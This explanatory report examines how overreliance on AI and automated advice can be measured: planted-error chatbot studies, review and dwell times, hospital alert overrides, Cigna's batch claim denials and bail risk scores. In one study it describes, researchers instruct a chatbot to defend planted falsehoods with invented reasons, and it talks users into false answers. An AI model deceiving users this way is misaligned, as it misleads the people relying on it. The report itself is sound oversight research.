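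The researchers tried three ways of making people more careful with the advice. They showed a standing reminder to verify it, highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or gave the reasoning but withheld the answer. On the logic questions, highlighting and withholding both led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more right advice, though that increase could have been chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, and it didn't do so for the jars. A company that counted only refusals could mistake general wariness for better judgement.

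Overconfidence has a similar effect. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people estimated how many questions they had got right. Those who overestimated themselves relied less on the AI than those who judged themselves accurately. Such people refuse many suggestions because they overestimate their own ability.

Acceptance can also rise for reasons unrelated to judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly rejected wrong advice in only 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They also found no sign that explanations changed responses to right and wrong advice differently, and they warned against interpreting the better score as a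 better ability to tell the two apart.

### Planted errors

These experiments all depend on knowing when the advice is wrong. The surest way to know is to use planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers deliberately put into a system's output to see whether users catch them. This also means that every user faces the same mistakes. If researchers have no record of what a user thought before seeing the advice, a specific enough error can still indicate where the user's answer came from. For example, a user who writes that a museum charges a price found only in the assistant's answer almost certainly got it from the assistant.

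Liu and colleagues combined planted errors with unusually detailed logging. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, to do three kinds of task with a chatbot built on GPT-4. They told participants to use the chatbot and take the experiment seriously, or risk a pay cut.

- In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how much they would help someone stranded on the Moon or in a desert. They did one scenario alone and the other with the chatbot, which gave a false ranking.
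- In the summary task, they condensed a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out "cells" where the article had "particulates".
- In the travel task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as wrong admission prices and places that weren't in the city.

Each attempt lasted up to 15 minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors and invent reasons for them when questioned. For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the quiz, the score was how much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it, scaled from the least affected participant to the most affected.

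A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying, pasting and any pause of more than three seconds. It also recorded whether each event happened on the task page or the chatbot page. After discarding incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

They cut each log into overlapping windows of between 10 and 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. A neural network called an autoencoder then compressed each window into 64 numbers, from which it had to rebuild the original sequence of events, so that similar sequences ended up with similar numbers. An algorithm grouped the windows that lay close together and produced 154 clusters. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 clusters whose overreliance scores looked alike in the data they used to build the clusters and in data they had held back. In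 18 of these, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers read through the 20 most typical sequences in each cluster and described five patterns:

| Pattern | Task | Participants | Behaviour linked to high overreliance | Behaviour linked to low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 32 | Five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
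| Reading the task first | Summary; trip | 22; 13 | None found | Scrolling through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | 25 | Going back to it for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
| Locating and editing | Summary | 34 | Fast scrolling, then pasting a long passage | Clicking on particular places to type and delete |
| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | 9 | A long pause on the task page, then typing and revising a question | None found |

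The counts come from the paper's summary of its results. The detailed text gives slightly different counts for every pattern except the last (for example, 36 people for copying and pasting).

The patterns in this study suggest that an analyst could learn more from what users do before and after accepting a suggestion than from the acceptance itself. Two people who paste the same paragraph count equally towards an acceptance rate, even if one of them then changes three words in the middle of it. That kind of editing was associated with catching errors.

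The nine people who paused are harder to fit in. They hesitated over the chatbot's ranking, wrote to it about their doubts and then adopted the false answer anyway. One of the questions in this cluster was "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a perfectly good objection. Another participant reported that "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." In a log, a pause followed by a challenge looks like someone taking charge, and here it went with being misled. (Time spent before accepting has problems of its own as a measure.)

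Liu and colleagues interpret this as noticing a problem and then failing to act on it, for example by checking elsewhere. That seems a little harsh on the nine participants, because the quiz rules limited them to common sense without outside information, and the only other party in the conversation had instructions to defend a falsehood. One could equally say that they responded thoughtfully to a surprising claim by asking for reasons, and were given bad ones. Either way, a logged challenge shows that the user doubted the answer at some point, but the analyst still has to look at what the user did afterwards.

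### Checking the patterns against users' accounts

After each task, the researchers also asked participants to explain in two sentences how they had reached their answer and used the chatbot. They then checked whether the accounts from people in each cluster supported or contradicted it. Several accounts fit their clusters well. People whose logs showed careful reading at the start wrote that they had formed a rough mental outline before turning to the chatbot, while some with high scores described pasting in the whole article and quickly checking the summary.

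This check is useful but weak. The paper presents the matches mainly through quotations, so readers can't tell how many accounts fitted the interpretation. The researchers also coded the accounts using categories aligned with the patterns they had already found, which makes agreement more likely. They acknowledge that the accounts were sometimes vague and tended to give an overall impression instead of reasons for particular actions. In pilot tests, they had asked participants to think aloud, but participants either fell silent or found it an extra burden.

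Each participant also has only one overreliance score per task, which applies to every window from that task. If someone reads carefully for two minutes and then pastes everything in the last 30 seconds, the two careful minutes also get a high score. Nor do the scores measure a person's general tendency to overrely. Participant P2148 was a high-overreliance user in the quiz, where they kept most of the chatbot's ranking, but a low-overreliance user in the summary, where they corrected its text.

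Some clusters come from very few people. The high-overreliance version of consulting the chatbot rests on seven people, and the pausing pattern on nine. Windows that start one second apart are nearly identical, so a cluster can contain many windows but little independent evidence. One test for keeping a cluster required that its scores not differ significantly between the two sets of data, and small samples pass such a test easily. The researchers partly guarded against this by also requiring the two averages to be close.

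Finally, the results are correlations. The time limit, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject may have made some people both paste more and check less. Liu and colleagues raise these possibilities and say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They still recommend that chatbots treat the patterns as soft triggers, for instance by highlighting names and numbers for checking when someone pastes often. That is a reasonable use of weak evidence, since a mistaken highlight does the user little harm. Labelling an employee as "not in control" on the same evidence would be harder to justify, because a mistake could do more harm.

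The method is also artificial. Twenty errors in one travel plan may be more than a current assistant would make, and people who notice several will probably become suspicious of the rest of the plan. In an ordinary week, Ana might see one wrong date among hundreds of correct ones, which is harder to notice. A company could plant errors that rarely, but it would need many sessions to learn anything and would have to keep uncorrected errors from reaching customers.

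### Competence, and choices with no right answer

The main objection to all these measures is that catching an error shows competence rather than autonomy. To correct a false admission price, a user has to read the line, suspect it and know where to look. Ana may do all this only to please her manager, and Ben may have good reasons not to check. Liu and colleagues concede that measures based on task outcomes can't distinguish considered reliance from blind compliance. The behavioural patterns they describe don't fully distinguish them either, because a person with good reasons to trust a source also pastes without editing.

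Part of the objection can be answered. Brown argued that false beliefs break the connection between patients' values and their actions. The same happens when a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller on a tight budget that a museum is free and she plans her day around it, since she hasn't chosen to spend the money. When a user misses an error about something that matters to them, and hasn't knowingly accepted the risk, the miss is a reason to think they didn't act autonomously in that respect. Catching an error is weaker evidence about autonomy because, like correcting a date in an email draft, it is better evidence of control.

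Many decisions have no single correct answer. For these, nobody can fill in the "right" and "wrong" columns for Ana and Ben, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examines how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral questions may be of this kind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative work and ethical judgements, and that it may also matter more there, since uncritical agreement can shape a person's identity and autonomy.

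Agreement, switching and weight of advice can still be measured when a decision has several defensible answers, because they need only a prior judgement and a final one. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) uses measures of this kind for such decisions, and examines how far a participant's first ranking of the options is from the AI's. But these measures capture influence, which a person may welcome. Suppose Ana intends to turn down a job in another city, the assistant suggests taking it, and she changes her mind. The measures would record the same switch whether she learned of a consideration she now finds decisive or gave in to fluent writing because she was tired. A refusal is also weak evidence of control, because people often discount advice that is far from their first opinion. Ana might have rejected the suggestion because it was far from her plans, without weighing it.

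Researchers could avoid this problem by judging advice against a standard the user has already set. If Ana has told the assistant that she won't move before her daughter finishes school, a researcher could plant a suggestion that she start the new job in March, which conflicts with what she said. She would need no special expertise to notice the conflict, only attention to what she had said she wanted, so a refusal would be closer to evidence of autonomy than a corrected price is. An acceptance would still be ambiguous, because Ana might have missed the conflict or changed her mind after talking to her daughter, and someone would have to ask her which.

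## Delays and time spent reviewing

Most logs also record how long a user took. In the first example, Ana and Ben each sent the draft 42 seconds after it appeared. A company that wanted to demonstrate human oversight could present those 42 seconds as review time, even though Ben spent them packing his bag.

A delay in a log can be a response time, a deliberate postponement or a timeout. Response time is the interval between the system's output and the user's first action. In a deliberate postponement, the user sees the output and chooses to deal with it later, usually by pressing something like "not now". In a timeout, the user does nothing before a deadline, and the system goes ahead, stops or asks again. A log that stores only the time until the matter was closed doesn't distinguish between these cases.

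| Event | What it would need before it counted as a decision |
|---|---|
| Response | The user had time to take in the output and meant the action that stopped the clock |
| Postponement | The user could have answered at once and chose to wait |
| No response before a timeout | The user saw the question and knew what would happen if they ignored it |

*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital log that nearly merges postponements with overrides. In seven American cancer clinics, an alert reminded staff to ask patients about smoking. Staff could press "Documented in Flowsheet", "Defer" or "Not appropriate", and the software recorded all three as "acknowledge/override warning". Only a separate field for the reason distinguished them, so an analyst without that field would count every postponement as an override.

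Deferred alerts came back after ten minutes, or when someone reopened the patient's chart. Staff spent an average of 52 seconds per visit postponing the alert and 53 seconds completing it, so the time alone wouldn't show which they had done. The completion button was also unreliable. Staff said they had finished the screening in 55% of the 5,121 visits where the alert appeared, but the records held results for only 32%. In some clinics, other employees handled the paperwork, and the clinic staff tended to press the button without doing the screening.

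Users may postpone a feature because they have no way to refuse it. If a product offers only "yes" and "not now", someone who never wants the feature has to keep choosing "not now".

Silence is the weakest of the three as evidence that a person is in control. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of an alert that recommended a heart drug. One interrupted the person ordering treatment, and the other appeared in a sidebar, where seven of 12 hospital clinicians didn't quickly notice it. A timeout would have logged a non-response from clinicians who hadn't yet noticed the alert.

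Timeouts distort average response times. If an assistant automatically sends a draft after 30 seconds without a response, the log shows only that the user did not respond within that time. Leaving these cases out or recording them as 30 seconds makes users look faster than they are. Reporting the share of timeouts separately is safer.

### What a fast response rules out

Response times are better at showing that someone didn't review something than that they did. The reason is that reading has a minimum duration but no maximum:

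```
minimum reading time = number of words / fastest plausible reading speed
```

One 30-word hospital alert warns that a patient appears to need irradiated blood products but that the doctor has ordered non-irradiated ones. If a doctor normally reads five words a second and can't take in more than ten, reading the alert would normally take six seconds and could not take less than three. A doctor who closes it after one second hasn't read it on that occasion. The test should use the faster speed so that it doesn't misclassify people who read quickly.

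Now suppose Ana and Ben's email draft was 120 words long. The minimum is then 12 seconds, and both pass easily at 42 seconds. They could have been reading carefully, but they could also have been confused, distracted or away from the screen.

A very fast response is stronger evidence that the user didn't read a draft than a slow response is that they did. Suppose that users read half of all drafts before sending them. They send a draft within five seconds 1% of the time if they read it and 40% of the time if they don't. They take over a minute 30% of the time if they read it and 20% of the time if they don't. Sending a draft within five seconds then lowers the probability that the user read it from 50% to about 2%, while taking over a minute raises it only to 60%.

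The test has limits even for fast responses. A doctor who has seen the same alert 50 times may recognise it from its first few words, so a quick click shows that the doctor didn't read the whole alert, but the doctor may still know what it says. The test works better for text that is new each time, such as an AI-written email. It also works better for approvals than for refusals, because a responsible person looks at all of a draft before approving it but can reasonably discard it after seeing one wrong name in the first line.

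### Hospital alerts

An alert's dwell time is how long it stays on screen before someone closes it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured dwell time for 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts for inpatients in under three seconds, and 26% in under two. For outpatients the figures were 39% and 9%.

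The published figures don't show that clinicians ignored two thirds of inpatient alerts, because some alerts take much longer to read than others. At ten words a second, the seven-word alert "A follow-up provider has not been designated" takes 0.7 seconds to read, and the blood warning takes more than four times as long. An analyst would have to apply the test to each alert separately, but the figures group the alerts into categories. Elias and colleagues think habit probably explains many of the closures under two seconds, but they can't rule out that clinicians recognised the alerts and responded sensibly.

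Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient safety alerts, compared with 2.6 seconds on other alerts. They may have taken the safety alerts more seriously, but these alerts were also rarer and possibly harder to interpret, and they more often required a typed reply or a changed order.

Dwell times for a new alert about high blood pressure are also hard to interpret. Clinicians had to acknowledge the patient's reading and explain what they planned to do. The median dwell time fell from ten seconds in the first two months to six seconds from the third month on. Clinicians may have learned where to look, or they may have stopped thinking about the answer. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether longer viewing led to better care, which the study did not measure.

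### Cigna's claim reviews

The best-known dispute over review time concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable, and flags mismatches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

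A low average like this one limits how many claims could have had a long review, because no review can take less than zero seconds. The doctors spent a total of 100 hours on every 300,000 denials, so they could have given a full minute to at most 2% of them, even if they spent no time on the rest. A high average would not show that most claims had a long review, since a few files left open over lunch could produce it.

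The 1.2 seconds per claim is probably an average over batches rather than the time anyone spent looking at a single claim. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One said it took ten seconds to do 50, or a fifth of a second per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Cigna did not explain the central figures, which came from its own spreadsheet, or answer detailed questions about them. Former Cigna doctors said those figures were denials.

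If the figures are right, they are strong evidence that doctors did not review most of these claims individually, but they don't show whether the doctors acted autonomously. A doctor could have studied the list, agreed with it and decided that mismatched claims needed no further thought, much as Ben may have decided about routine emails. But Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases, which is the kind of outside pressure that self-determination theory treats as a threat to autonomy. Even if a doctor freely chose not to review the claims, that choice would be a weak defence under a law that requires a doctor to review them.

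A longer review can still be too short. A 2024 follow-up article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, found that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Some of the company's doctors reportedly objected that this wasn't enough time to do the job well. Four-minute reviews would pass almost any test based on minimum reading time.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. The judge allowed some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to go ahead, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

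The case is set for trial on 30 November 2027. According to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the two remaining plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

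### Longer looks at code suggestions

A study of programming students offers some evidence about slower responses. Hutchison and colleagues logged the acceptances and rejections of 55 students, who had an hour to work on a single standard exercise using a tool called Clover. Some of Clover's one-line suggestions were planted errors, which the researchers call attention checks, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students didn't know about the checks in advance, and failed one if they accepted the line unchanged.

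The researchers compared students using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted with the tab key, and share of checks failed | .73 |
| Average dwell time, and share of checks failed | −.26 |
| Average dwell time, and share of suggestions accepted with the tab key | −.47 |
| Average dwell time, and number of tests the finished program passed | −.17 |

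The first correlation is large partly because of how the measures are defined. Failing a check means accepting a bad line, so a student who pressed tab to accept every suggestion would fail every check. The result still shows that students who accepted often were not filtering out the bad lines well. Passing a check is harder to interpret because ignoring a suggestion counts as a pass, so a student who never looked at Clover's suggestions would have had a perfect score.

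Students who took longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation (−.26, with 55 students) falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two rankings share about 7% of their variation. The paper's results link longer dwell time to slightly worse programs, although its discussion describes the link as a slight improvement. The researchers conclude that dwell time doesn't seem to relate directly to critical engagement, which seems right.

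Dwell time is an imprecise measure of how long students spent reviewing a suggestion. The average was 12.2 seconds, which is a long time to read one line of code. Clover made its suggestions when students paused in their typing, so they probably spent some of that time thinking about their own code. The measurement also ended at the student's first action, so it missed any checking after an acceptance. Students with shorter dwell times ran their programs more often (a correlation of −.47), and the researchers suggest that some may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to test them. Hesitation doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some users paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its false answer.

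### How the clock can mislead

Analysts have to decide how long a gap between actions means a user has stopped paying attention, and the measured time depends on that choice. In *Study of the Use of Property Probes in an Educational Setting* (2025), students often left a programming tool idle in the background while they worked on something else. The study therefore counted only periods in which each event followed the previous one within a set time. Suppose a user clicks at 0, 40, 90 and 500 seconds. An analyst who allows gaps of up to one minute would count 90 seconds of use, while one who allows gaps of up to ten minutes would count 500.

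Elias and colleagues discarded any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes, because the clinician may have left to do something else. This cutoff is reasonable, but it would keep an alert left open during a nine-minute coffee break and discard one left open for 11 minutes while a doctor looked up the patient's history. Software can stop the clock when a browser tab is hidden, but it can't detect whether anyone is looking at a visible one. In an extreme case, *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* found that a hospital's medication alerts stayed on display for a median of three days.

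Response times are also skewed by a few very long ones, which pull the average above the median. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, doctors who didn't open the patient's record after an alert kept it on screen for an average of 26 seconds, but the median was 15. The Duke figures for inpatient safety alerts imply an average of about ten seconds, twice the median. A company that reports only its average review time will usually make its users look more careful than most of them are. The share of approvals made in less than the minimum reading time would be more useful.

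Pooling everyone's responses also skews the overall figures towards the people who see the most alerts. At Duke, 5% of clinicians (189 people) saw 41% of the alerts. People also work at different speeds. The Clover students' average dwell times ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds, and someone reading in a second language may look more diligent than a colleague who reads fast. Comparing each user's times with their own usual pace avoids some of these problems.

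Finally, the interface can create the delay. Clinicians spent a median of 2.2 seconds on inpatient alerts they only had to accept and 7.1 seconds on those that required a typed reply or a menu choice. Elias and colleagues suggest that extra steps might make people think longer about critical alerts, but typing takes time even if they don't. If a company locks the "approve" button for 15 seconds, every approval of a 120-word draft will pass the minimum reading test, including Ben's. Chatbots that display their answers word by word also lengthen the measured time if the clock starts at the first word.

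An analyst can avoid some of these problems by checking whether response time increases with the length of the text. If Ana reads her drafts, she should take noticeably longer over 200 words than over 50. This should hold even with a locked button, provided the longer drafts take her more than 15 seconds to read. Ben's times should barely change. The comparison needs many drafts from each person, and it would show that Ana reads what she sends, but not why.

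## Overriding warnings and automated decisions

The word "override" can mean dismissing a warning about one's own decision or replacing a decision the system made. For example, Ana overrides a warning if the assistant tells her that a file she attached to an email is confidential and she sends it anyway. If the assistant books a meeting for three o'clock and she moves it to four, she overrides the assistant's decision.

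Inattention lowers the override rate for automated decisions but raises it for warnings that don't block the user. An automated decision stands unless someone steps in, so a user who isn't paying attention overrides nothing. Many warnings just appear beside the text, so a user who never notices one carries on, and the log may record an override. A pop-up that blocks the screen requires at least a click, but the dwell times at Duke's hospitals suggest that users can click with little attention.

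### Medication alerts

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from hospitals, where researchers have audited responses to medication alerts since at least 2000. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against a database of rules and often against the patient's record. It may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys, or that the drug interacts with another one.

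Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Average override rates ran from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, doctors and other reviewers also read patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate, meaning roughly that they made clinical sense for that patient. They approved of between 29.4% and 100% of them, depending on the study. The ranges are wide even for a single type of alert:

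| Alert about | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interactions between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

(Eight of the 23 studies have no appropriateness figure in the review, so the right-hand column rests on the other 15.)

Override rates alone can mislead, because a higher rate can go with better decisions. In a study of kidney alerts in intensive care from 2009 to 2011, clinicians overrode 74.4% of the alerts, and reviewers considered 27% of the overrides appropriate. In a study from 2016 and 2017, clinicians overrode 97.1%, and reviewers considered 87.5% appropriate. If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 54 of every 100 alerts in the earlier study and about 12 in the later one. The two studies may have covered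 different rules and software, so the difference isn't evidence that clinicians improved.

Overrides that the reviewers judged inappropriate do seem to have been riskier for patients. Across all alert types in the later study, there were 16.5 actual or potential harmful drug reactions for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers who could see what happened to a patient may have judged the doctor more harshly, which would exaggerate the gap.

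Many hospital systems ask doctors why they are overriding an alert, and their answers are the closest these logs come to recording a motive. The most common answers in the review were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These are self-reports, and doctors may have to pick a reason just to get past the alert. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the doctors were aware of the danger or had monitored anyone. When a doctor promised to monitor a patient, an analyst could look for the relevant blood test in the patient's record over the next few days. The appropriateness figures also depend partly on these self-reports, because reviewers considered the stated reason when deciding whether an override was acceptable.

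### Two override rates from one emergency department

At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, a medication alert appears as a line of text under the prescription while the doctor is entering it. The doctor can carry on without responding to the alert or giving a reason. Two studies of the hospital's emergency department produced very different override rates.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months from July 2016, during which 611 doctors entered 748,339 medication orders and received 102,887 alerts. Doctors didn't answer the alerts, so the researchers had to infer overrides from what happened to each order. A dose alert counted as overridden if the doctor left details such as the daily dose and the number of days unchanged, and an interaction alert if the doctor ordered both drugs. Other alerts, such as those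 for allergy and pregnancy, counted as overridden if the doctor completed the order without adjusting it. By these rules, doctors overrode 65,616 alerts, or 63.77%.

To check the rules, a doctor and a nurse independently classified a sample of alerts of each type. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, which corrects for chance agreement). After they settled their differences, the rules matched their classifications 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the rules correctly identified whether a doctor had changed an order, but the definition did not cover whether the change lasted.

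Less experienced doctors overrode a larger share of their alerts, which doesn't fit the idea that overrides come from confident, experienced judgement. Residents, who are still training, overrode 64%, while senior faculty overrode 56%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' condition and the types of alert and drug. Doctors also overrode fewer alerts for the most severely ill patients (57%) than for the least ill (69%). They may have taken more care over the sickest patients, or the alerts for those patients may have been more useful.

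In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues examined alerts from August 2019 to June 2020, using patients' records as well as the log. They found that many doctors deleted a prescription after an alert and later re-entered it. In the log alone, the deletion looked like an accepted alert. They counted it as an override if the doctor reissued the identical prescription to the same patient within 48 hours. They reported an override rate of 92.9%.

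Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting these to be the least relevant, and excluded alerts about drug interactions. They then drew 382 cases, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not overridden. The log's override rate in this sample was therefore 52.4%, which reflects how the researchers drew the sample. The 92.9% rate should be compared with this 52.4%, and it does not show that the department's true rate had been 92.9% all along or had risen by 29 percentage points.

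The hospital had also replaced its alert database between the two studies. Park and colleagues compare their result with a different earlier figure, 61.9%, from *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020). That study covered 2.7 million alerts from the whole hospital, including its wards and outpatient clinics, so the comparison also reflects differences between departments.

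Nor is 92.9% a direct count of repeated prescriptions. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor's response was appropriate. The researchers then calculated the override rate from those labels. They counted an override when an irrelevant alert had an appropriate response (340 cases) and when a relevant alert had an inappropriate one (15 cases):

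```
override rate = (340 + 15) / 382 = 92.9%
```

The panel couldn't decide six cases, and the calculation counts them as non-overrides. Before discussing their disagreements, the panel members agreed only moderately about relevance (kappa 0.47) and less about the doctors' responses (0.28), so the decimal place in the result means little.

Even so, the labels would have to be badly wrong for the log to be accurate. If all 200 logged overrides were genuine, then at least 155 of the 182 cases (85%) that the log classed as not overridden were also overrides. The 95% accuracy in the earlier study by Yoo and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they checked whether doctors changed the order at the time, not what the doctors prescribed the next day.

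### What "accepted" means in a log

The extra information changes how the doctors' behaviour looks. The panel considered only 28 of the 382 alerts relevant to the patient:

| Alerts | Overridden, from the log | Overridden, from the record review |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant (28) | 14 (50%) | 15 (54%) |
| Irrelevant (354) | 186 (53%) | 340 (96%) |
| All (382) | 200 (52%) | 355 (93%) |

In the log alone, doctors appear to have overridden relevant and irrelevant alerts about equally often, as if they weren't reading them. The records suggest they were more selective, since they dismissed nearly all the irrelevant alerts but only about half of the relevant ones. Some of this difference may come from the labels used for the right-hand column, because a reviewer who sees that a doctor prescribed the same drug again may be more inclined to call the alert irrelevant.

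The study also shows that an appropriate override doesn't require thought. The panel approved of the doctors' responses in 353 cases, or 92.4%. A doctor who ignored every alert would have done slightly better, with 354, because that many alerts were irrelevant, but would have missed all 28 that mattered. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence of judgement when most alerts are irrelevant.

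A log may mark a warning as "accepted" whenever the user changes something after it appears. A user could cancel an email when the assistant warns her that the attached file is confidential, then send the same file from her phone ten minutes later. The log would still show that she had heeded the warning. To find out what she did, an analyst would have to track the file until she either sent it or decided not to.

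Following the prescription for longer creates a new ambiguity. Suppose a doctor sees an alert about a patient's weak kidneys, deletes the prescription, checks the latest blood test and prescribes the drug again that evening. The 48-hour rule correctly classifies the outcome as an override. But the doctor stopped because of the warning, looked for evidence and then decided, which is better evidence of control than scrolling past the alert. Logging the deletion, the blood test and the new prescription as separate events, rather than as a single "override", preserves this difference.

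Other hospitals define an override differently. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, which covers one institution in the first half of 2023, counts an alert as overridden if the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it. By this definition, someone who clicks "acknowledge" without reading hasn't overridden the alert. In the cancer clinics' smoking log, the software used one label for both acknowledging and overriding. Researchers can avoid relying on such labels by watching people respond to alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed staff prescribing on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. But direct observation can't cover millions of alerts, and people may behave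 differently when someone is watching.

A few bad alerts can also account for much of a hospital's override rate. In the 2023 data, 11 of the institution's 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, and the rest 74.9% of the time. Fixing or switching off the 11 would lower the hospital's overall override rate without any change in how clinicians respond to alerts.

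Override rates can also rise over time. In Cha and colleagues' study, they began to rise after a year, and doctors' rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Doctors may have learned which alerts they could safely ignore, or they may have grown tired of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes one version of this tiredness as cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to handle.

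### Judges and child-welfare workers

Replacing an automated decision is usually more deliberate than ignoring a written warning. Judges in Kentucky provide a large-scale example. When someone is arrested there, a risk assessment estimates how likely they are to commit a new crime or miss their court date. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the recommended default is release without a cash payment.

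According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge departed from this default about two thirds of the time. If judges had always followed it, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points after the assessment became mandatory. It actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%. (More defendants went free than the judges released without payment, presumably because some could afford bail.)

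The overrides are good evidence that the judges had control. They could reject the recommendation, they often did, and doing so changed what happened to the defendant. The overrides are weaker evidence that the judges considered each case. A judge who sets bail for everyone charged with a certain offence, whatever their score, would have a high override rate out of habit. A judge might also override because releasing someone who then commits a crime is more likely to make headlines than detaining someone needlessly. Such a judge controls the decision but may be acting under the kind of outside pressure that Deci and Ryan distinguish from choice.

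Recommendations can influence people even when they often override them. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. The judges' decisions changed too, so the recommendations had an effect separate from the information about risk. A log of overrides would not show this effect because it doesn't include what the judge thought before seeing the recommendation.

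*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studies child-welfare workers in the United States who take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a period, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the score. The workers considered the scores but did not follow them blindly, and their freedom to contradict the tool reduced the effects of the wrong scores.

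The mistakes were accidental, but they served the same purpose as errors planted in an experiment, and the calls were real. The paper notes that people may behave differently in a laboratory, where no child is at risk. The workers had a fair chance of noticing the mistakes because the correct information about a family's history was still in the data system. An override here is stronger evidence of control than one in Kentucky, since researchers knew which scores were wrong and that the workers could have found out. The paper describes the workers as having autonomy to contradict the machine, which is what this report means by control.

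### Override rates in law

Override rates matter to regulators because European law treats the ability to override as part of human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises this as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard those outputs. The paper adds that providers of chatbots and AI agents now pass much of this work to their users by asking them to check answers and approve actions.

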